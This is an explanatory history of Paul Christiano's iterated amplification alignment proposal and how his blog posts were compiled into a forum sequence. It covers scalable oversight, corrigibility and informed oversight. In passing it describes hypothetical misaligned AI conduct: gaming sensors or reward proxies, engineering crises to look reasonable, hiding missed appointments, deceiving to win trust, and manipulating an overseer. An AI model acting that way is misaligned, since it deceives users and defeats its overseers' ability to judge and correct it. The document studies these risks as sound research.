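# How iterated amplification was compiled and explained beyond Paul Christiano's blog

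## What iterated amplification proposes and why it needed explaining

Iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a proposal for training AI systems that are more capable than the people who supervise them but remain aligned with their operators' interests. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was working at OpenAI when the idea became widely known, developed it from about 2014 in posts on his blog, ai-alignment.com. The plan is to train a series of models. A person supervises the first, and each later model is trained by an overseer who can use many copies of the model before it.

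Most people who know the proposal learned it from a summary, FAQ, podcast or course rather than from the blog. These explanations differ on points that affect whether the proposal could work.

### The problem

To train a machine learning system, developers need a training signal, a way to evaluate how well the system is doing. People can supply one by demonstrating a task or judging the result, though some tasks are too complex for either. A person can show a model how to sort photographs and can tell which of two summaries of a page is better, but nobody can demonstrate how to design the best transit network for a large city or reliably judge a finished plan. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes such goals as "beyond human scale".

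One way round this is to reward a model for consequences that people can measure, such as passenger numbers or customer satisfaction. The model may then find strategies no human would have thought of. But the measured quantity is only a stand-in for what people want, and Ajeya Cotra warns in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), the best-known short account of the proposal, that fully optimising even an almost-right stand-in could be disastrous. Training a model to copy a human expert is less risky, but limits it to roughly the expert's level. Cotra takes this trade-off as the problem to solve, asking how people could build an aligned agent far more capable than the best humans if they can align only agents that closely replicate human behaviour.

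Researchers now treat the question as part of scalable oversight, the general term for methods of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) describes it as weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones, and models the chance of success as a function of the capabilities of both. Christiano's approach aims to keep the overseer at least as capable as the system it supervises.

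### One round of the scheme

Suppose a city wants to know whether a tram line along the river would carry more passengers than the buses it would replace. Hugh, Christiano's stock name for the human overseer, has a model that can answer small questions but not this one. So he breaks it into questions about how many people ride the buses now, how many live within walking distance of the planned stops, and what happened to passenger numbers in similar cities. He gives each question to a separate copy of the model, reads the answers, follows up where they seem incomplete, and draws his own conclusion. This is amplification, in which an overseer and many calls to the current model together form a system that is slower but more capable than the model alone.

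Hugh and his helpers then work through many similarly difficult questions. In a step called distillation, developers train a new model on the results until it can quickly produce answers that took the team an hour. In the next round, Hugh has copies of the new model, each able to handle a question as large as the tram one, so he can take on a larger question, such as which of four routes the city should build. This stronger team oversees the training of the next model.

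Cotra writes H for the human and A for the model, which compresses the loop into a line:

A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

Her pseudocode starts from a randomly initialised model, which puzzled some readers because such a model can't help H. According to the comments, H can ignore the model in the first round, so the first trained model learns from a person working alone.

Hugh may not stay in charge, despite what the formula suggests. *My understanding of how IDA works*, a page on Issa Rice's personal wiki, Issawiki, describes stages in which the models eventually become better than Hugh at both splitting and answering questions. A team of models led by another model then produces the training signal, and Hugh occasionally answers a question about his preferences. The page treats this change as essential because if a human had to understand and direct everything, the resulting AI could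 not keep up with rivals trained without that restriction. "Overseer" therefore refers at first to a human, and later to a human with AI assistants or a team of models.

### The ideal behind it

If the loop ran forever and every copy were perfect, Hugh's helpers would be copies of Hugh, each with helpers who were also copies of Hugh, and so on. Christiano called this tree HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". Nobody can build it, but it is useful to analyze. If such a tree would give bad answers, a model that faithfully imitates it will give bad answers too, however good the machine learning.

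HCH relies on the assumption that a difficult task can be split into subtasks that separate workers can do without seeing the whole, an approach called factored cognition. In Cotra's strong version of this assumption, a person above some threshold of general ability could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve, given unlimited time, memory and assistants of similar intelligence, and at least some human experts are above that threshold. She names a nonprofit, Ought, that was gathering evidence on the question. Issawiki raises the natural doubt that one piece of a hard problem may contain nearly all the difficulty, and that breaking up that piece may take the very intelligence the scheme was supposed to supply. It is much less obvious that the discovery of a new mathematical concept can be divided this way than that a tram forecast can.

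A reader's comment under Cotra's post turns the growth of the tree into arithmetic. Let the starting model be a rock, and let each round join one human with two copies of the latest model. If model n stands in for p(n) people, then p(0) = 0 and p(n+1) = 1 + 2p(n), which gives

p(n) = 2^n − 1

Model 1 imitates one person. Model 2 imitates a person with two assistants, three people in all, and model 3 imitates seven. By round ten the figure is 1,023, and by round twenty it is over a million, though in no round does the human do more than one person's share of the work on any question. (The GreaterWrong copy of the comment has lost the superscript and prints 2n − 1, which would make ten rounds worth 19 people.)

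The sum is a count of people, and it translates into capability only under generous assumptions. One is that each distillation is perfect, so that a single fast model captures everything the group below it would have done. Real training loses something each time, and the losses carry over into later rounds. If every simulated person made a serious mistake once in a thousand questions, independently of the others, the chance that all 1,023 got through a question without one would be about 36 per cent. Christiano's remedy, which he calls reliability amplification, is to combine several copies of a model so that the random failures of a few do not decide the outcome. This does not correct a mistake that all the copies share. Another assumption is that the task can make use of 1,023 people, each of whom sees only one question and the answers of two assistants.

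### What "aligned" means here

Christiano sets a fairly modest standard for the models in the series. An AI is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, whether or not it succeeds. An assistant can still be intent-aligned if it misreads a timetable and books the wrong flight, but not if it books the right flight to win trust for a later fraud. Corrigibility, in Christiano's sense, is a disposition to keep people informed, in control and able to correct the system. He hopes this disposition can pass from model to model more robustly than a complete description of human values could, because a corrigible model with a gap in its understanding of what people want would help them find it.

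An approval-directed agent is one way of building such a system. It chooses the action its overseer would rate most highly, whereas a goal-directed agent chooses the action it expects to bring about some outcome. Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* defines an action's rating as whatever Hugh, the overseer, would say if someone asked him to rate the action instead of Arthur, the AI, taking it. Hugh may consult Arthur before he replies. This already involves amplification, because a weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter one, which can then oversee the next.

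Christiano rests the whole construction on three hopes:

- If an overseer is smarter than the agent in training, developers can safely use the overseer's judgement as the agent's objective.
- Training can work with very sparse feedback, so the overseer may be slow and expensive to run.
- A team of aligned agents can be smarter than any one of its members and still be aligned.

If all three hopes held, a team of the best agents trained so far would always be fit to oversee a slightly smarter successor. The reasoning works like a mathematical induction whose base case is an aligned human. Like any induction, it fails if one step fails: if the overseer misses a fault in one round, every later model inherits it. Sparse feedback is the least discussed of the hopes, but the proposal depends on it heavily. A team that needs an hour per judgement cannot score millions of training steps, so the model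 has to learn from a small number of judgements.

### Imitation or reward

"Distillation" covers two different procedures. Under imitation, the amplified team does the task and the new model learns to produce the same output. Under reward, the new model proposes an action, the team scores it, and training pushes the model towards actions that score well. Cotra allows either, provided the technique is "narrow", meaning it keeps the model close to behaviour the overseer already understands. One commenter under her post observed that the word "overseer" also changes meaning between the two, since the overseer is a passive template under imitation and oversees the model only under reward.

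The commenter with the rock and the two copies thought the choice between imitation and reward decided whether the scheme was safe. A model that imitates a group of 2^n − 1 people should be about as safe as the group. The commenter judged a model that optimises for the group's score unsafe, because it may find actions that please the judges for reasons they have not noticed. The argument for reward is that judging is often easier than doing. A model limited to imitation can at best equal the team that trained it, and may lose out to systems whose developers took the risk of using reward.

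An exchange in the same thread shows how hard it is to keep a reward narrow. Cotra had described rewarding an agent for how reasonable each of its choices seems. One reader asked whether such an agent would engineer situations in which some choice looked especially reasonable, like a villain who creates a public danger in order to be seen defeating it. A reply proposed rewarding each step from state s₀ to state s₁ by the change in a human's estimate of how good things are, V(s₁) − V(s₀). The agent would then lose as much reward by creating the danger as it would gain by removing it. The reader answered that the intermediate values cancel when these differences are added up, leaving only the value of the final state minus that of the first, so an agent that maximises the total is back to pursuing outcomes. The defence was that pursuing outcomes is acceptable over short horizons, when the aim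 is to get roughly human-level behaviour from human-level oversight. That seems right for one early round but is less reassuring for a late one, where the human at the top may no longer be able to estimate how good a state is.

Training with reward also creates the problem Christiano calls informed oversight, which is how to let an overseer know what a model is doing and why. A team smarter than the model overall can still score an action wrongly if it cannot see why the model took it. A reader who knows only the imitation version will struggle to see why Christiano gives this problem so much attention.

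### A proposal in pieces

In early 2018, there was no single complete statement of all this for newcomers to read. Christiano had written the relevant posts over several years as working notes, and they linked heavily to one another in no fixed order. Some also existed as copies on Arbital, an explanatory website. His terms changed as he wrote. He used "approval-directed bootstrapping" and a scheme named ALBA before "iterated amplification", and he used "benign" for some of what he later called "corrigible" and "aligned". Issawiki's *Iterated amplification* has a 28-entry list of terms that Christiano often uses, and several entries cover two or three terms.

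In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, and granted that it had a huge number of possible problems and missing pieces. He referred entrants to his blog posts for a description of the approach. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote up his objections that March, and MIRI later published them as *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He saw "a lot of free variables" in what Christiano might mean, and could find no consistent setting of them under which the whole scheme worked. Each reply he got seemed to settle one difficulty while making others worse. Yudkowsky was criticizing the scheme, but his objections also suggest that it had not been explained clearly, since he had been able to question Christiano directly and was still unsure what the proposal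 was.

Readers without that access depended on comment threads for clarifications, which tended not to be added to the published texts. In her summary, Cotra assumes that the first model reaches nearly human-level ability. Christiano told the commenter Vladimir Slepnev that he would probably correct this. Someone later commented under the summary that neither published version had changed, so only readers who found the thread would know that the assumption was misleading.

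Readers clearly wanted something shorter. In *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra*, a LessWrong post of 5 March, habryka (2018) linked to the summary, called it "very understandable" and asked to repost the whole text. Other retellings followed, and an ordered sequence of Christiano's own posts appeared that November.

The versions differ on whether the proposal addresses the limits of human feedback, the safety of superhuman AI, or the need to match less careful competitors. They also differ on what amplification consists of, whether a human has to split up the tasks, whether the next model learns by imitation or by reward, and why it should stay aligned. The early texts agree that the proposal is unfinished. Cotra calls it a template with "slots" for procedures that do not exist yet, and OpenAI, whose experiments covered only simple algorithmic tasks, describes the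 idea as "in its very early stages".

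## How the blog posts became an ordered sequence

Christiano's posts were made into an ordered sequence for the launch of the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers could discuss technical work on alignment. The LessWrong team was building the forum in 2018 and wanted to include introductory reading for newcomers to the field. Oliver Habryka, LessWrong's lead developer, wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018) that the team had worked with researchers to create three sequences of posts. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI wrote one on embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Rohin Shah compiled one on value learning, in which an AI infers what people want. Christiano selected and arranged the third, on iterated amplification.

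Established researchers were not the main audience. Before the launch, the team asked people it had invited to the trial version to rate, from one to five, how much they wanted to read different kinds of work. The 34 who replied rated clearer explanations of existing research 3.7 on average, below new theoretical work (4.4) and new machine learning work (4.2).

The forum opened on 29 October 2018, which is also the date on the sequence's collection page. Christiano's sequence took turns with Shah's essays on value learning and Garrabrant's mathematical exercises, at about one post a day across the three. A line at the foot of each post pointed to the next day's reading from another sequence. Christiano's was to have a new post every two or three days. After a preface, the first post came out on Tuesday 13 November, and the seventh was due on the 25th. The pace then dropped, and the last post,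 "Meta-execution", was announced for 8 February 2019. The 22 posts therefore took 87 days, whereas at the planned rate they would have finished in early January.

### The planned list and the final one

An early version of the collection page, which still describes the sequence as "upcoming", has the same five parts in the same order as the final version. It lists 24 posts and no preface. The final version omits two posts from the end of the last part, "Universality and security amplification" and "Approval-maximizing representations". It also omits the planned appendix, an FAQ by Alex Zhu under four headings: the goal of the research, how it builds aligned systems, whether such systems would still be useful, and the current state of the work. Neither page gives a reason for the cuts. Zhu's FAQ, the only section arranged around questions an outsider would ask, circulated separately.

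The dates in the final list below are those of the earliest versions. The last column counts only Alignment Forum comments, so it leaves out some that were posted only on LessWrong.

| Part | Post | First version | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preface | Preface to the sequence on iterated amplification | November 2018 | 3 |
| 1. Problem statement | The Steering Problem | 2014 | 2 |
| | Clarifying "AI Alignment" | 7 April 2018 | 73 |
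| | An unaligned benchmark | 11 March 2018 | 0 |
| | Prosaic AI alignment | 2016 | 6 |
| 2. Basic intuition | Approval-directed agents | 1 December 2014 | 2 |
| | Approval-directed bootstrapping | 2014 | 0 |
| | Humans Consulting HCH | 2016 | 0 |
| | Corrigibility | 2017 | 3 |
| 3. The scheme | Iterated Distillation and Amplification (Ajeya Cotra) | March 2018 | 7 |
| | Benign model-free RL | 2017 | 0 |
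| | Factored Cognition (Andreas Stuhlmüller) | 2018 | 1 |
| | Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts | 2018 | 0 |
| | AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification | 2017 | 16 |
| 4. What needs doing | Directions and desiderata for AI alignment | 2017 | 1 |
| | The reward engineering problem | 2016 | 1 |
| | Capability amplification | 2016 | 1 |
| | Learning with catastrophes | 2016 | 1 |
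| 5. Possible approaches | Thoughts on reward engineering | by January 2019 | 19 |
| | Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance | 2018 | 8 |
| | Reliability amplification | 2016 | 1 |
| | Security amplification | 26 October 2016 | 2 |
| | Meta-execution | 2016 | 0 |

Christiano wrote most of the sequence. The exceptions are all in the third part, described on the collection page as the core of the sequence. That part opens with a summary by Cotra, so readers who discovered the scheme through the sequence first met it in Cotra's words. It also includes a talk by Stuhlmüller, of the nonprofit Ought, on splitting up tasks, and its fourth entry is the OpenAI paper, which Christiano wrote with two co-authors.

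### Putting the problem first

Christiano put two posts from the spring of 2018 in second and third place and most of the technical notes from 2016 last, as open problems and partial answers. In order of writing, the list would open with the three essays from 2014 and continue with the 2016 notes, and the definition of alignment and Cotra's summary would come near the end. Christiano's arrangement suggests a plan worked out from a clear statement of the problem, but that statement was written late.

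The first part contains several different statements of the problem. In *The Steering Problem* (2018), Christiano asks whether someone who can use human-level cognitive abilities as components, without being able to look inside them, could write a program as useful as a well-motivated human with those abilities. His example is an AI that has to run an academic conference. Its builders could try to specify exactly what makes a conference good, but the requirements are too varied. They could have it imitate successful organisers, but it would never do better than they did. Or they could have it maximise the participants' reported satisfaction, but if the survey were superficial, they would get a conference designed to score well on it. Cotra later used a similar dilemma to introduce the whole proposal.

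The definition of intent alignment comes next. Then, in "An unaligned benchmark", Christiano describes a powerful system that he thinks developers might build and expects to be unsafe. It learns a model of what will happen next, searches through long sequences of actions, and prefers those whose predicted results people score highly. Such a system would have an incentive to make its sensors show good results, and this may be easier than improving the world. Its networks might also learn wrong goals that happened to produce good behaviour in training. Christiano wants a safe AI that performs nearly as well, because the further aligned AI falls behind, the more pressure everyone will face to use unaligned AI instead. "Prosaic AI alignment" adds the assumption that powerful AI could come from scaling up existing machine learning methods, without any new insight into intelligence.

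A reader who starts here learns that the proposal has to be competitive before learning what it is. Cotra's summary instead presents the problem as a trade-off between capability and alignment. On the collection page, Christiano describes the problem as "both narrower and broader than you might expect". It is narrower because intent alignment does not rule out mistakes, and broader because a solution has to work for whatever systems competitors are building.

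Readers commented most on the definition of alignment, and "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'" drew 73 of the 147 comments in the table. Shah liked that it separates what an AI is trying to do from how competent it is, because he thought failures in what an AI is trying to do were much more likely to end in human extinction. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposal, found the separation useful but objected that it puts problems such as protecting people's values from manipulation by other AIs under "competence", where they look less pressing. He also said that MIRI had already been using "alignment" in a broader sense. Christiano replied that he had adopted the word in 2017, after an email discussion with people at MIRI, and had meant to follow their usage.

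### Why the 2014 essays come second

Christiano says on the collection page that the intuitions in the second part, though much less formal, "may be more important than the scheme itself". The four essays in that part build on one another. "Approval-directed agents" replaces the AI's goal with the overseer's judgement of each action, which requires a very good overseer. "Approval-directed bootstrapping" proposes getting one by having each agent help oversee its successor, and "Humans Consulting HCH" describes the ideal that this process approaches. "Corrigibility" gives the reason to hope that the agents stay aligned during the process.

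Christiano published the first of these essays in December 2014, arguing with people who expected advanced AI to pursue goals and asked how to choose the right ones. His agent, Arthur, takes the action with the highest expected rating from a human, Hugh. The action has to look good to both of them, so the quality of Arthur's decisions cannot exceed the lesser of their two abilities. Christiano answers that Hugh's ability can grow. Because the rating is hypothetical, Hugh can take far longer over each decision than would be practical, or judge Arthur's reasoning one small step at a time. He can also have assistants, including Arthur, which is an early form of iterated amplification, four years before the sequence.

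Arthur's choices depend on how Hugh rates them. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Christiano suggests two repairs. Hugh can refuse to give a high rating to any crossing that Arthur did not know was safe, or he can make his ratings reflect the stakes. For example, he could give needless waiting 0.995 and still give driving onto a bridge that collapses a 0. The expected rating for crossing is still 0.99, but for waiting it is now just over 0.995, so Arthur waits. Christiano adds that Hugh will do this better if he understands what Arthur is thinking.

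A comment under the sequence version may give the best short case for presenting the intuition before the scheme. The commenter argued that a goal-directed AI needs an extremely intelligent overseer to make sure its goal is exactly right, whereas an approval-directed one may need an overseer only slightly smarter than itself, who can correct it as it goes. If so, this holds for any training method. The commenter noted that the argument assumes the agent has no information hidden from the overseer.

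Another reader objected that if an unlimited computer showed a simulated Hugh a description of every possible action and picked the one he approved of most, it would find a description that brainwashes him. The reply was that Hugh should ideally be smarter than whatever process generates the actions, which is what iterated amplification is meant to achieve. The exchange shows the connection between the second and third parts more clearly than the essay does, because Christiano wrote the essay before there was a scheme to connect it to.

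### One outline and several variants

The collection page describes "Benign model-free RL" as the general outline of iterated amplification. "Benign" is roughly Christiano's older word for "aligned", and model-free reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system to choose actions that earn reward without building an explicit model of its surroundings. The outline leaves three methods to be filled in, one for learning rewards, one for amplification, and one for making the result robust, meaning reliable even on unusual inputs.

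"Benign model-free RL" comes second in its part, after Cotra's summary. Christiano writes that the part's first four posts describe variants of one idea from different perspectives, and he recommends that readers who find one of them clearest concentrate on it and skim the rest. Forum members seem to have followed this advice, since "Benign model-free RL" has no comments there and the lowest score in the sequence, 5 points compared with 24 for "Corrigibility".

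That advice has a drawback, because the fourth and fifth parts are organized around the three places in the outline. The two posts on reward engineering belong to the first place, and the posts on capability, reliability and security amplification mostly belong to the second. "Learning with catastrophes" and "Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance" deal with robustness. A reader who skims the outline and relies on Cotra's version, which has two operations, amplifying and distilling, will not easily see where "Learning with catastrophes" fits.

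The four variants also differ in how they treat training. Cotra allows either imitation or reward, while the outline is built around reward. Stuhlmüller is mainly concerned with whether people can divide up hard thinking at all and gives training less attention, while the OpenAI paper reports training models on simple algorithmic tasks. Someone who took the advice literally and read only Stuhlmüller could think iterated amplification was a way of organising human work.

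### Old text in new surroundings

Christiano edited the posts lightly, and traces of their earlier versions remain. According to a note at the end of "The Steering Problem", the post is an abridged version of a 2014 document that later posts in the sequence had mostly superseded. The older text on Arbital has numbered sections. The sequence version drops the numbers but still refers readers to "section 3" for reasons not to work on the problem and to "section 4" for possible approaches, neither of which is there. It also keeps "Will a third party win the US presidency in 2016?" as an example of a question for a machine to forecast, two years after the election. The 2014 prediction that machines probably would not reproduce human abilities in the next few decades remains too, with no comment on whether Christiano still held it.

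An earlier version of the document, a forum post on the steering problem, opened differently again. In it, Christiano complained that work on AI safety moves too quickly from a vague question to a precise one, and that much of the opportunity for error lies in that first step. That opening would have explained well why the sequence spends four posts on the problem. The version he reprinted opens by contrasting his question with mainstream AI research, which suits AI researchers better than people arriving from LessWrong.

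The edits to "Approval-directed agents" change its meaning. The Arbital copy says that some ways of building AI probably cannot produce approval-directed agents. One is a search that treats candidate agents as black boxes and selects them by their behaviour. Such a search would have little data about approval and no control over the agents' internal workings. An agent that won approval in every test might also not seek it elsewhere, just as humans do not reliably maximise reproductive fitness even though evolution selected them for it. Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, is open to much the same objection because it adjusts a network step by step to improve its measured performance. On the essay's original reasoning, approval-direction therefore looked like a poor fit for the systems that the sequence is about.

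The sequence version keeps the passage but adds a note above it, in which Christiano says he no longer agrees with the conclusion and now thinks that powerful black-box search or gradient descent can probably produce approval-directed agents. Making that work, or understanding exactly what stands in the way, had become his main priority. In a second note, he says that the method he can now aim for most resembles "learning from examples", which the 2014 text treats as the hardest case and the one he felt least comfortable with. Anyone who knows the essay from Arbital has missed these large changes of mind. Christiano also writes in the first note that a clear account of the newer work will "hopefully" appear by the end of 2016, so he must have written the note before then, and nobody updated it when the post went out in November 2018.

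"Security amplification" gives two conflicting assessments of its own proposal. It concerns inputs that make a system behave badly, such as a phrase that confuses it or an argument that persuades when it should not. The proposed remedy is meta-execution, in which many copies of an agent each handle a small piece of an input and none sees the whole. For example, if an agent fails whenever it reads a certain three-word phrase, one copy could handle each word while others work out how the words relate, so the group understands the phrase though no copy has read it. An attacker would then have to manipulate the copies into producing the phrase themselves. A later addition to the introduction says it is "now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work". The outdated conclusion, unchanged from 2016, still proposes meta-execution and says that whether it can work is an open question.

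Corrections raised in the comments did not always make it into the posts. During the argument over the definition of alignment, Christiano said he should not have called the problems it excludes "much less urgent", because a definition is a bad way to settle priorities, but the phrase is still in the post.

### What stayed on the blog

Christiano left many of his posts out of the sequence, which includes only four of the first nineteen titles on the Arbital page *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*. Readers can do without many of the others, such as "Delegating to a mixed crowd" and "Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem", because they aren't part of the argument that leads from the problem to the scheme, but some of the omissions matter more.

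The essay on informed oversight is the most serious omission from the sequence, because readers encounter the problem repeatedly. It underlies the remark that Hugh should understand what Arthur is thinking. In "Security amplification", Christiano says that distillation needs informed oversight but does not explain there how an overseer might get it.

The sequence also omits Christiano's essay on act-based agents, which could have saved readers some confusion about imitation and reward. The essay groups together agents that do what the user would approve of, agents that do what the user would tell them to do, and agents that learn the user's preferences about the task in hand. All three are concerned with the user's short-term wishes and need no complete theory of what the user values. Christiano thinks this shared feature is what matters for safety. Without the essay, the move from approval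 in the second part to imitation in some of the third looks like a change of plan.

Christiano had restated the approval idea at least twice by then. In *Abstract approval-direction* he wrote that its advantages and problems had become much clearer over the previous year. In *Concrete approval-directed agents* he started from a powerful reinforcement learning algorithm and asked how to build a useful system from it, which is much closer to the sequence's setting. He reprinted the first version, which is the least technical and most readable of the three. It suits a part devoted to intuitions, but it needed those notes to bring it up to date.

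The sequence also omits ALBA, the 2016 scheme that preceded iterated amplification. That omission is easier to defend, since "Benign model-free RL" serves the same purpose in more general terms. Leaving out "Strong HCH" is harder to justify. It describes a richer version of the tree, in which people can hold longer exchanges with their helpers and include references to other helpers in their messages. Meta-execution uses these references, so the last two posts of the sequence depend on an idea that the second part never introduces.

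The essays on universality concern how far amplification can reach. "Universality and security amplification", one of the two posts cut from the plan, is about whether an overseer who sees only small pieces of a problem can still reach every conclusion that a less restricted one could. It would have followed "Meta-execution" and discussed the difficulty that the added note in "Security amplification" only mentions. In January 2019, while the sequence was still coming out, Christiano published "Towards formalizing universality", about when an overseer can be said to know everything that the system it judges knows. The sequence therefore ends on a 2016 proposal that he had partly given up, while he was publishing his current thinking on the same question elsewhere.

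### Incomplete lists

Some readers saw an even shorter sequence. One commenter noticed that "Security amplification" and "Meta-execution" were missing from the overview, although a line at the end of the post before each one listed it as next in the series. The full collection page includes both. Another stored copy of the list includes "Security amplification" but lacks "Meta-execution" and "Corrigibility".

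The second gap matters more. "Security amplification" briefly describes meta-execution, in enough detail to follow the argument, but nothing else in the second part replaces "Corrigibility". Without that post, a reader goes straight from an ideal tree of human copies to a training scheme, with little reason to think that imperfect copies would stay on the user's side.

The same copy numbers the parts from zero, so "The scheme" is number 2, although the text beneath it refers to it as the third section. In the preface, Christiano suggests that some readers start with the third section. A reader who looked for number 3 would start instead with "What needs doing", a set of open problems in the scheme, before reading about the scheme itself.

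### What the preface promised

Christiano writes in the preface that the collection is for readers who want a "somewhat detailed" understanding of iterated amplification and something more structured than his blog. It covers the motivating intuitions, a definition and some open questions, and is meant to give readers enough background to follow most public discussion of the subject. He calls the proposal a research programme rather than a worked-out solution, though he also thinks it is the most concrete framework available for aligning powerful machine learning systems. He says the posts will be easier for people who have read other work on alignment and know some machine learning, statistics and online learning (the study of systems that learn from data as it arrives), but that readers could reasonably start without this background and skip whatever depends on it.

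He also tells readers that they can skip the first part if it doesn't interest them, but that if later parts bore them, "it's probably not going to get any better". Some may prefer to begin with the scheme and go back afterwards, and people who already understand it can browse the last two parts. The posts contain many links, not always to earlier posts, but he designed the sequence to make sense when read in order without following them. After the first part, each post should stand on its own and answer a basic question raised by those before it.

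The forum presented the sequence more ambitiously. Habryka hoped the three collections would be "a major part of how new people get involved" in alignment research. Years later, the site's *Welcome and FAQ* still recommended Christiano's sequence to people new to the field as one of four "great introductory sequences", although it was a set of working notes with prerequisites.

Rafael Harth, who had read the whole sequence and much of it twice, wrote in a comment on "The Steering Problem" that he was still confused by the structure of the first part and could not see why it included this post. The post asks how to make good use of a system that already has human-level abilities, whereas iterated amplification is about training a system from the ground up, and the later posts seemed to him to address intent alignment. He expected an opening post to connect closely with the scheme, so when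 this one did not, he suspected that he had misunderstood something.

Ben Pace, a member of the team that built the forum, defended the post. He said it was the first thing that made him feel he understood the motivation for Christiano's research, because it connects a problem civilisation is likely to face with a specific open question. He agreed, though, that it assumes human-level performance and that much of iterated amplification does not. When the other posts came out, he would understand a particular detail very clearly without seeing why it was interesting.

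Harth's objection seems right about the text. "The Steering Problem" is a good essay about why usefulness is hard to specify, but its exact formulation plays little part in what follows, and Christiano notes that later posts supersede most of the original document. Even its definition of usefulness needs background that the preface does not mention. A program counts as more useful than Hugh for some purpose if people can efficiently convert any project that relies on Hugh into one that relies on the program. One reader asked why it was not enough for the program to be able to achieve the purpose. Christiano answered that his definition was the usual way to compare usefulness in computer science, and that a program that could in principle do the job is no help to someone who cannot work out how to use it.

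A newcomer who reads the posts in order, as people generally do with an introduction, reaches the first full description of iterated amplification in the ninth post after the preface. The preface does tell readers that they may skip the first part or start with the scheme.

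## Two short accounts: Cotra's summary and the OpenAI paper

That ninth post, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, is by Ajeya Cotra, who was working at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. She wrote it for Christiano's blog in early 2018, naming the scheme IDA and reducing it to a loop that fits on a page. That October, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described the same loop for machine learning researchers and reported OpenAI's first experiments with it.

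Jan Leike, then a researcher at DeepMind, considered these two texts the clearest accounts of what Christiano was trying to do. They give different reasons for doing it. Cotra asks how an AI could become very capable and stay aligned. The OpenAI paper is about finding a training signal for tasks that nobody can judge, and it mentions alignment mainly as one reason for wanting such a signal.

### Broad and narrow training

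Cotra starts with developers who want to train a learner, A, to be a good personal assistant. She supposes that A would become far better at this than any human if the developers could specify exactly what a good assistant does. They can't, so they have to choose among training methods, which she arranges from broad to narrow.

Broad reinforcement learning gives A an occasional reward based on how satisfied people are with the eventual consequences of its actions. In broad inverse reinforcement learning, A tries to infer people's deepest long-term values from their behaviour, perhaps using a detailed model of human irrationality. Both methods let A go beyond human strategies, but A then optimises a proxy for what people want.

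Imitation learning is the narrowest method. A copies an expert, for example by learning to produce actions that a second model can't distinguish from the expert's. Narrow inverse reinforcement learning infers only the short-term aims behind someone's actions, and narrow reinforcement learning rewards A frequently for how reasonable each choice looks.

Reinforcement learning can therefore fall at either end of the range, depending on what people evaluate. An assistant rewarded once a year for its client's satisfaction might learn to hide missed appointments. One rewarded for each email it drafts has less to gain from hiding anything, but it is unlikely to reorganise the client's work in ways the person marking the emails would not have thought sensible. Cotra says that narrow methods significantly reduce the risk of misalignment but do not eliminate it, and that they severely limit capability.

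### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

Cotra then explains the scheme by comparing it with AlphaGo Zero, the program DeepMind trained to play Go without any human games. Its policy network, p, assigns a probability to each possible move in a position. A slower procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, uses p to guide its exploration of many lines of play and produces better probabilities. Training then adjusts p to predict the result of the search directly.

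Suppose p gives a certain move a probability of 30 per cent, and the search, after following up the consequences, raises it to 70. After training, p gives the move close to 70 per cent without any search. The next search starts from this better guess and can look further ahead. The process stops when p already predicts the result of the search. In Cotra's terms, the search amplifies p and the training distils the search back into p.

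The comparison illustrates how a model could improve by imitating a slower system built from itself. Christiano used it when a commenter under *Prize for probable problems* doubted that amplification could reproduce creative insight, since searching all possible ideas would take exponentially long. He replied that AlphaZero, the successor program, also faces an exponentially large tree. It explores a small part of the tree, trains a model to imitate the result imperfectly, and uses that model at the edges of the next search, which in effect reaches deeper. In the same thread, he said the difficult problem was doing this without introducing harmful optimisation.

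The comparison with AlphaGo Zero is much less helpful on that problem. Cotra says that tree search is a fixed and well-understood algorithm, whereas in IDA a human directs the amplification. For Christiano and colleagues, the key difference is that iterated amplification has no external objective. AlphaGo Zero is a form of expert iteration, in which an external objective, such as winning the game, guides the training. In iterated amplification, what counts as a good answer depends on how the human splits questions and combines the answers.

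Another commenter on the prize post listed the advantages AlphaZero gets from having the rules of the game in place of H, the human. The rules determine the winner without error, the whole board is visible, and the model being trained can neither advise the judge nor choose what the judge sees. The commenter suggested removing some of these advantages and checking whether training still converges. This would test the part of the analogy that matters for safety. AlphaGo Zero's success is evidence that the loop can increase capability, but its judge never had to rely on the program it was judging.

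### From A[0] to A[2]

In Cotra's example, H first trains a model called A[0] by imitation. It understands instructions in English, writes emails and arranges meetings as H would. A[0] has no abilities that H lacks, but it works much faster, and H can run many copies at once. H asks one copy to find the best time for the client's regular team meetings, another to choose the client's lunch, and a third to balance the client's budget. H and the copies together make up Amplify(H, A[0]), which costs more to run than A[0] alone but makes better decisions.

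This team then oversees the training of A[1], which learns by a narrow method to reproduce the team's results quickly. Next, H works with copies of A[1], and this new team oversees the training of A[2].

To support the claim that the team is more capable, Cotra points out that a chief executive can get orders of magnitude more done in a day by delegating. Her example illustrates this well, but meetings, lunch and the budget are separate tasks, each of which H could manage alone. They show how H gets more done, but not how a team could answer a question too hard for any of its members. To show that, an example needs partial answers that all contribute to one decision, as in the OpenAI paper's comparison of two transit systems.

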